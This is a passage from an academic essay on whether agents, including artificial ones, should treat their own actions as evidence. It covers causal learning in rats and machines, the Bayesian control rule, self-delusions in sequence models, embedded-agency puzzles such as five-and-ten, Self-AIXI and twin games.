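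Even if the rats did reason causally, the experiment wouldn't show that they saw their own acts as special. Someone who watches a neighbour press the doorbell also has no reason to expect a visitor. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) make this criticism in another paper, saying that the original study treated pressing the lever like any other possible cause. A follow-up by Kenneth Leising and colleagues, *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats* (2008), compared the rats' own actions with other events. The rats' expectation of food fell when they produced the tone by pressing the lever, but not when another external event preceded the tone. An agency theorist would welcome this result, but the feeding sequence could explain it equally well, since only a rat that presses the lever is in the middle of that sequence.

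Blaisdell and Waldmann (2011), in a chapter on causal cognition, write that a successful agent needs causal representations that mirror the world. On that view, representing causes makes agents successful, whereas the agency theory derives the representation of causes from success. The rat experiments can't show which view is right, because the animals had spent their lives moving about and finding food before the training began.

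### Learning from other people's experiments

A machine, unlike any animal, can learn solely by imitating records of another agent's actions. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained artificial agents this way, using records of an expert. In each record, the expert faced a small system of variables with unknown causal connections. The expert first changed the variables one by one to see what happened, then used what it had found to raise a particular variable as far as possible.

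The imitators never chose anything during training. The researchers then let them act on new systems, including some with causal connections that had never appeared in the records. The imitators experimented as the expert had, discovered the new connections and used them. They couldn't have inferred these connections from correlations in the training records. They had learned a procedure, roughly "change each variable, see which change helps most, then repeat that change". Someone can learn such a procedure by watching, just as a student can learn from a film how to run a drug trial.

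In a more difficult environment, where the agents had to find out which feature of some objects mattered, explanations in words helped them to generalize. Lampinen's group also found that a language model trained only to predict the next word could carry out a similar strategy after reading a few examples that included explanations and reasoning. (Developers now usually train language models by trial and error as well, so most current models are no longer purely passive learners.)

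The claim that a learner must act to acquire causal strategies is therefore false, at least for machines. But the learning was "passive" only in the sense that the learner didn't choose the acts. The records contained many interventions by the expert, and much of what people write is about things they have tried. The agents also had to intervene at the end, because watching had taught them how to find the new connections but not what they were. So the results are compatible with the weaker claim that somebody has to act. They don't show that the agents generally thought of their acts as interventions, and imitators can go wrong by treating their own outputs as evidence.

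Waldmann and Hagmayer mention methods that extract causal structure from correlations alone, which a machine might be able to use on records in which nobody had intervened. Suppose that a bell rings whenever either of two coins lands heads. The coins are uncorrelated with each other, but each is correlated with the bell. If the bell caused both coins to land as they do, the coins would normally be correlated too, so a watcher can infer that the bell is an effect. The inference relies on assumptions about how causes produce correlations, including the causal Markov condition, and it can't distinguish between many other causal structures. But it can show the direction of some causal connections without an agent and without using the order of events. An agency theorist would have to say that the watcher's assumptions already contain the idea of a cause, which on her theory we get from acting.

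### What a robust agent must know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that chooses well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The changes are interventions on the environment's variables, and the agent knows which change has occurred. The closer its choices are to the best possible, the more accurate the model must be, and a perfect agent must have learned the true model.

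The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Take the barometer again, with low pressure on half of all days, and imagine an agent that has to decide whether to shelter. Sheltering is better if a storm is more likely than not. An experimenter announces that he will push the needle down with probability *q*, and will otherwise produce a storm. As the needle has no effect on the weather, the probability of a storm is

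0.45*q* + (1 − *q*)

and the agent should shelter until *q* reaches about 0.91. An agent that relied on correlations would replace 0.45 with 0.73 and shelter whatever *q* was. By finding the value of *q* at which the agent changes its mind, the experimenter can work back to the figure of 0.45. If he gets the same figure when he holds the needle up, the agent's choices imply that moving the needle makes no difference to storms. Richens and Everitt show that enough questions like this reveal the whole causal model of the variables that matter to the agent, except in rare cases where the numbers happen to balance exactly.

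The theorem doesn't show how the agent acquired this knowledge. It also doesn't require the agent to store anything like a causal diagram, since all the information could be spread through its habits of choice. Most importantly for the agency theory, the agent's decisions don't affect the variables in question. It chooses whether to shelter, but it doesn't influence the weather. One of Dummett's trees could be such an agent if it could close its leaves before a storm. So a creature that could never intervene might still need to separate causes from correlations, because other things intervene in its world.

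Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), extended the theorem to agents whose acts do change their environment, such as a robot that moves tools around a factory. Richens, Everitt and two colleagues reached a related conclusion in *General agents contain world models* (2025) about agents that can achieve many different goals, each requiring a series of steps. Someone could use such an agent's choices to estimate the probability that each of its acts will lead to each result, and the estimates become more accurate as the agent manages longer series of steps. An agent that cares only about its next step needn't have learned these probabilities.

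This later theorem is about the results of an agent's own acts, and in that respect it may seem closer to what Menzies and Price had in mind. It assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment before each act. Nothing hidden can then influence both the act and what follows, so the ordinary conditional probability of a result is the same as its probability under an intervention. The woman in the café can't see everything that influences her order, so we can't conclude from the theorem whether she has to distinguish what her order causes from what it merely indicates.

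## Should an artificial agent treat its own actions as evidence?

If a program learns as it acts, the question of whether to treat its own actions as evidence arises at every step, because the record it uses to choose its next action includes all its previous ones. The question is harder if the program was trained to imitate an expert. An expert's actions are good evidence of what the expert knew, and the program's own actions look just like an expert's in the record, so the program could wrongly treat them as the same kind of evidence.

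Suppose that one of two buttons, left or right, is the correct one. An expert who knows which it is presses it 90 per cent of the time. The correct button gives a reward on 80 per cent of presses and the other button on 20 per cent. A program has learned all this by watching experts, but nobody has told it which button is correct today, so it starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. It presses left at random and gets no reward. If it counts its own press as evidence, it calculates:

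Left is correct: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09

Right is correct: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04

Its credence that left is correct becomes 0.09 / 0.13, or 0.69. If it treats the press as an intervention, it leaves out the factors of 0.9 and 0.1, which describe how experts choose:

Left is correct: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

Right is correct: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

Its credence is then 0.20. The first calculation makes the program more confident in a button that has just failed. If the program presses left again and fails again, the first calculation raises its credence to 0.84, while the second lowers it to 0.06.

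### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, worked out the general form of the second calculation. They imagine a designer who doesn't know which of several environments a program will face, but could write a good controller for each. The designer can give the program all the controllers, weighted by how likely each environment is. Ortega and Braun argue that the program's actions give it no evidence about the environment, because it produces them itself. They therefore object to using Bayes' rule to update the weights after every action as well as every observation.

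They compare the program to a statistician who has fitted a model to real data and uses it to generate simulated data. She wouldn't add the simulated data to the real data and refit the model, since the simulated data only reflect what she already believed. But if she gives the simulated data to someone whose next batch of real data depends on them, she needs them to interpret that batch. She should take account of the simulated data when she predicts the response, but not treat them as evidence about how the world was beforehand.

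If θ is the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* the observation, the two ways of updating are

Counting the action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Treating it as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The action still appears in the last term of the second line, because a missing reward means something different after pressing left than after pressing right. Under the Bayesian control rule, the program picks an environment at random according to its current weights, does what the controller for that environment would do, and updates the weights using only the second line.

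*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) describes a case in which the control rule learns exponentially more slowly than the best possible controller. Suppose that one environment gives a reward only after ten presses of A in a row, and another only after ten presses of B in a row. The best controller can identify its environment by pressing A ten times. The control rule starts with equal weights, so it chooses between A and B at random each time and needs about a thousand presses on average to get ten the same in a row. The paper suggests letting the program stay with one controller for several steps.

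In the button example, the program could also reach 0.20 without using an intervention. It pressed left at random, so the probability of that press was 0.5 whichever button was correct. If 0.5 and 0.5 replace 0.9 and 0.1, the two probabilities cancel and the result is 0.20. The program's mistake was to use an expert's probabilities for a press that no expert had made. An accurate description of how it chose would correct this just as well as the control rule does. The tickle defence worked the same way, by adding what the woman knew about her own desire.

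### Delusions in sequence models

Language models made the problem more pressing, because they predict the next word from everything before it, including words they wrote themselves. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call the resulting errors self-delusions in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). In one of their experiments, a program imitated an expert at a game with five levers. The best lever paid out on 75 per cent of pulls and each of the others on 25 per cent. The expert pulled the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

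With these figures, a program that counts its own pulls as evidence becomes more confident in a lever each time it pulls it, whether or not the lever pays. The pull multiplies the odds in that lever's favour over any other by 6, and a failure to pay divides them by only 3. In three runs of 20 pulls, this program settled on the best lever once and mostly pulled bad ones in the other two runs. A program that treated its pulls as interventions tried more levers at first and was mainly pulling the best one by the end of each run.

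A language model can make the same error with facts. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a hypothetical model that is asked who wrote a certain research paper. It has no information about the author, so it guesses "Maxwell". In its training text, people who named an author usually knew who the author was, so the model treats the name as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and bases the rest of its answer on the guess. If developers add such answers to the training data, the next model will learn the error too.

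Ortega and colleagues point out that the error is small when observations are informative. Suppose the correct button gives a reward on 95 per cent of presses and the other on 5 per cent. After one failed press, the program that counts its press as evidence has a credence of 0.32 in left. This is well above the correct 0.05, but it is now falling. The error disappears if the record contains everything the expert knew. This seems to be why the passive imitators in Lampinen's experiments did well, since the expert they copied had to discover the causal connections through actions they could observe.

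To remove the error in other cases, Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which the program acts and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what the expert would have done. The program is scored on the probability it had assigned to the expert's action, not on the action it took. This way it learns to choose well in situations that its own choices have produced. The expert must be available throughout training. If the program has only old records, the method fails as soon as the program does something that the recorded expert didn't do, because the record doesn't show what would have followed. The program also can't switch to another record that begins with its own action, because the hidden fact may have been different there. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

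Douglas and colleagues prove that, for programs that can act and see the results, repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions eliminates these delusions. The new training records include the actual results of the model's own guesses, so it stops treating a guess as a sign of knowledge. Developers already do something like this when they turn a language model into an assistant by training it further on its own answers. The difficulty remains for a model that learns only from other people's records.

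Retraining also corrects a related mistake about the future. In a card game that Douglas and colleagues describe, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time regardless of the later cards, and everything else loses. Players who choose at random win a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond and half the time after starting with a heart. A model trained on these players and asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a heart two times in three. Yet it would always win after starting with a diamond, because every winner who started with a diamond also picked diamonds in the other two rounds. The model is treating its first card as evidence that a random player will choose the other two. If it retrains on its own games, the odds that it starts with a diamond double each time, from 1:2 to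 1:1 to 2:1 and so on.

Most programs that learn by trial and error avoid these problems in a simpler way. As Ortega and colleagues explain, engineers usually leave the controller out of the model. The model has a separate set of predictions for each action but assigns no probability to the action itself, which is the structure Spohn preferred for human decisions. Such a program can't mistake its own action for evidence, because its model doesn't include anything that produces actions.

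### Five dollars or ten

Leaving the agent out works less well if other parts of the world depend on what kind of program it is, or if it can read its own code. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the difficulties for an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it models. Their main example is a program that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and the rules of the game. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten.

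This looks safe, but given enough time the program always takes the five. Let S be the statement "if the program takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The program finds it and takes the five.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true as well, because in logic "if p then q" counts as true whenever p is false, and the program doesn't take the ten.
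3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program can establish this much by studying its own code.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.
5. So S has a proof, and the program takes the five.

Like Ramsey's man with the cake, the program makes its conditional true just by not taking the action in the "if" clause. Ramsey's answer was to use conditional degrees of belief, but a program that is certain it won't take the ten can't calculate them for that action, because the usual formula would divide zero by zero. A deliberator may hold such beliefs directly, as Ramsey thought, but a programmer still has to specify where they come from.

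Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody has explained in general how an agent that knows its own behaviour should work out what its other options would lead to, though they don't expect future machines to fail at choosing the larger bill. People work out the results of their other options easily. Someone who is sure she will take the ten may think she would have to be blind to take the five, but this strange idea does no harm because she takes the ten anyway. The program reaches an equally strange conclusion about taking the ten, and so it takes the five.

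### Keeping the agent uncertain

No real program can be certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty makes the calculation possible but not sensible. Suppose that a robot always turns left at a fork unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, and that a damaged robot soon wrecks itself. If it turned right, it would almost certainly be damaged, so turning right looks disastrous by the EDT formula. The robot therefore always turns left, even if the path on the right is better. The ray causes both the right turn and the wreck, so the correlation between them is spurious, which was also the problem for EDT in the smoking case. Treating the turn as an intervention gives the right answer, because the robot then has the same small chance of damage whichever way it turns.

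Another remedy prevents the program from proving what it will do. Before it does anything else, it looks for a proof that it won't take a certain option, and if it finds one, it takes that option at once. A proof of S would now lead to a proof that the program doesn't take the ten, and the program would find that proof and take the ten. So no proof of S can exist, as long as the program's reasoning is sound and its search is long enough.

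The rule prevents the program from ever proving that it will do the sensible thing, even when it will, so it can't use that certainty in planning. The rule is also dangerous if the reasoning contains an error, because a program that mistakenly "proved" that it would never drive off a cliff would drive off the cliff. Like a small chance of hardware failure, the rule leaves the program uncertain about what it will do but doesn't guarantee that its beliefs about the other options are reasonable.

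A more common remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each option at random and learns from the results. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a version in which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. With the bills, a program that chooses at random once in every hundred choices will take the five about once in 200, losing only 2.5 cents per choice on average, and will soon learn that the ten is worth $10. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) applies forced exploration to an idealized agent that predicts the value of each action directly, without simulating the world. With a small fixed probability, the agent ignores these predictions and acts at random.

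Exploration is riskier when some actions can't be undone, because a robot that tries everything will eventually try something that destroys it. Random trials can also mislead an agent about the results of its normal behavior. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. If the agent steals once as a random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may forgive it as an oddity. The agent would then conclude that stealing is profitable. But if it adopted stealing as its normal policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't hire it.

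The guard is a problem for Price's view that an agent should give her own free choice the same conditional probabilities as a random one. A random theft is an intervention because it doesn't result from the policy the interviewer has read, whereas a deliberate theft and the interviewer's decision both result from that policy. Price could reply that the agent should experiment with policies instead of single acts, by choosing a policy at random before the interview. That would give the right answer, but it changes the question from what to do now to what sort of agent to be.

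### Agents that predict themselves

Some researchers have taken the opposite approach and built self-prediction into the agent. They start from AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000 and that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans its whole future by working through every possible course of action. It assumes it will carry out its plan, so it has no beliefs about what it will do.

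In 2023 Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced most of this planning with prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about its own policy, the rule that determines how it acts. For each option, it estimates how well things would go if it took that option now and then behaved as it expects to. It takes the option with the highest estimate and updates its beliefs about its policy. Since it keeps choosing the best available step, it gradually learns to expect this of itself, and its forecasts improve. In a small set of experiments, an approximation to Self-AIXI beat an approximation to AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others.

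Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives a good reason for wanting an agent to forecast its own actions. Suppose a robot is cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms scrambles its circuits and makes it misbehave. An agent like AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn from experience that it misbehaves there, and stay out.

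Such an agent may also trust itself too little. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 10, staying put 8 and drowning −90. Jumping in is then worthwhile only if the agent is more than 98 per cent sure it will swim. If it is less sure, it stays on the island and never finds out whether it would have swum. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's in the long run, but they have to assume that such doubts don't persist, and Wyeth complains that this nearly assumes the conclusion. He tried to give a clearer condition under which an agent that trusts itself enough does nearly as well as possible, but he has acknowledged an error in this attempt.

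The proof also assumes that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among those it considers, and Catt and colleagues didn't show how to meet this assumption. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) supplies a suitable set of policies. It relies on an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult it. If a program, like the contrary switch in Ismael's discussion, would do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts, the oracle answers at random.

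Self-AIXI is consistent with what survived of the DARC thesis. It forecasts its later behaviour, which Levi and Price allow, and its forecast of the present act isn't a reason for choosing that act. Since it updates its beliefs about itself only on its actions and its beliefs about the environment only on what it observes, its act isn't direct evidence about anything outside it. This is close to Ramsey's claim that a present decision is irrelevant to the past, except that here the designers have built in the irrelevance. But the separation may not last. Wyeth argues that an agent of this kind with a reflective oracle can learn from experience, at least roughly, that it is part of the world.

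Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, remove the separation from the start. Their agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to universes in which it takes that action and less to the others, so its action can be evidence about anything. They describe this as a form of EDT. They argue that an agent inside the world has good reason to expect connections between its own actions and those of other agents, because other agents may share its origin or have arrived at the same solution to a problem. They also prove that these connections follow from a preference for simple hypotheses, since a universe containing two similar agents takes less information to describe than one containing two unrelated agents.

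This agent doesn't have to repeat the button mistake, because its model includes the program that is acting, not just the experts it once watched. If it assigns some probability to the true universe, its predictions become accurate over time. But this is guaranteed only for the actions it actually takes, so something like the five-and-ten problem can return. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.999 in a universe where it takes the five and the bills are worth their face value, and 0.001 in a universe where it takes the ten and the ten is worthless.

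| | It takes the five | It takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the act counts as evidence | $5 | $0 |
| Value if the act is an intervention | $5 | $9.99 |

If it counts its act as evidence, taking the ten would convince it that it was in the universe where the ten is worthless. So it takes the five, which is what the first universe predicts, and never corrects its beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs dogmatic, and they prove that any fixed way of behaving looks best under some beliefs. Agents that treat their acts as interventions can also have dogmatic beliefs, for instance that everything untried is fatal. But Meulemans and colleagues accept that treating acts as evidence may make the problem worse. The remedy they consider is more exploration, which has the dangers already described.

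### Two copies of one program

The best case for counting one's own act as evidence comes from a game in Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021). The players are two copies of a deterministic program, each designed to get money only for itself. They are far apart and receive exactly the same inputs. Each can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000.

| | The other copy sends | The other copy takes |
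|---|---|---|
| This copy sends | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| This copy takes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and CDT implies for the same reason that each copy should take the $1,000. But the copies can't act differently from each other, so each gets $1,000 if they follow CDT and $1,000,000 if they both send the money. Carlsmith points out that one copy can get something written on the other's distant whiteboard just by writing it on its own. He thinks a copy misunderstands its situation if it considers what would happen if it took the $1,000 while the other sent the million.

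A causalist can answer that the copies who take the $1,000 are unlucky in their opponents, as she would say of people who find Newcomb's opaque box empty. This is less persuasive here, because no predictor rewards one kind of agent, and the opponent is harmful only because it reasons in the same way. The answer also doesn't help a designer who has to choose one program for both machines. That choice causes both actions, so even a causalist would install a program that sends the money. This doesn't prove that each copy would be irrational to take the $1,000, but a designer wants a program that will do well, and in this case that is one that takes account of what its own act indicates.

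Forced exploration would lead the copies astray. Suppose that they play many rounds and normally take the $1,000, but each sends the million at random in one round out of a hundred, independently of the other. When one copy sends, the other also sends 1 per cent of the time, so sending brings in $10,000 on average, while taking the $1,000 brings in $11,000. Each copy will therefore learn that it should keep taking the $1,000. The independent randomness has removed the link between their acts, just as a coin toss removes the link between the barometer needle and the weather. The barometer experiment was designed to remove that link, but the copies would have become rich because of theirs.

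A reader of Carlsmith's essay, under the name Dweomite, raises an objection that recalls the five-and-ten problem. If both copies are deterministic and have taken the $1,000, then "this copy sent the million" contradicts the facts about their code, and anything follows from a contradiction. One can therefore prove both that the other copy would have sent the money if this one had, and that it would still have taken the $1,000. Carlsmith rules out the outcomes in which the copies act differently because they are impossible, but given the code, one of the two outcomes he keeps is also impossible.

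Meulemans and colleagues answer this with an agent that doesn't know which program it is running, so it gives some weight both to universes in which it sends and to universes in which it takes. The copies match in nearly all of these universes, so the agent can compare sending with taking without supposing anything it knows to be false. This answer depends on the agent's ignorance of its own code, and it works best for exact copies. Demski and Garrabrant consider the idea that an agent's control over programs like itself should decrease as they become less similar, but they don't know how to measure this. Meulemans and colleagues propose measuring similarity by how much shorter a joint description of two programs is than separate descriptions, although nobody could compute it exactly.

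The program's random press is no evidence about which button is correct, because the correct button neither depends on the program nor influences the press. The two copies' actions come from the same code, so each is evidence of the other. A program with an accurate model of how it chooses could treat its act as evidence in both cases and get both right. A program without one has to guess, and treating its act as an intervention is probably the safer guess, unless something else in its world runs on similar code or has read its code.

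### Where the ideas come from

Ortega and Braun's rule has the same structure as Ramsey's claim about decisions, since a program following it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about what was already the case. But they take their method from Pearl, and argue for it by comparing actions with simulated data rather than by analysing deliberation. Ortega and colleagues also stress that nobody can apply the rule without knowing the causal structure. For example, if pressing a button determined which button was correct, the press would be excellent evidence about the buttons. Because the rule requires causal knowledge, it can't support the view that the idea of a cause comes from ignoring the evidence of one's own actions.

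Demski and Garrabrant draw on the philosophical literature about Newcomb's problem. They also consider a suggestion that sounds much like Price's, that what would happen if an agent acted differently is subjective and "invented by the agent". They reply that the puzzle remains, because intelligent agents do something when they choose well, and a designer needs to know what it is. Price could accept this, since his anthropology aims to explain what agents do. But his account describes creatures that already know how to deliberate, and it doesn't supply the method Demski and Garrabrant are looking for.

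Meulemans and colleagues make the most use of philosophy, mainly evidentialist work. They cite Jeffrey and Ahmed, and they base their account of how such agents would settle into stable behaviour partly on Spohn's 2003 work, which allows players' decisions to depend on one another. Their agent still respects Spohn's earlier view of act credences in one way. It has a credence about its next act, but the ideal version ignores that credence when it chooses and considers only what each act would indicate.

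Meulemans and colleagues also connect their theory with free will. On their account, several actions are open to an agent even in a deterministic universe, because it doesn't know which universe it is in or which policy it is following. If it learned exactly which program it was running, only one action would remain open, and it would face the same problem as the agent choosing between the $5 and $10 bills when it asked what the other actions would lead to. Ismael explains openness differently, since her chess program has to compare its moves even if it knows its own physical state completely.
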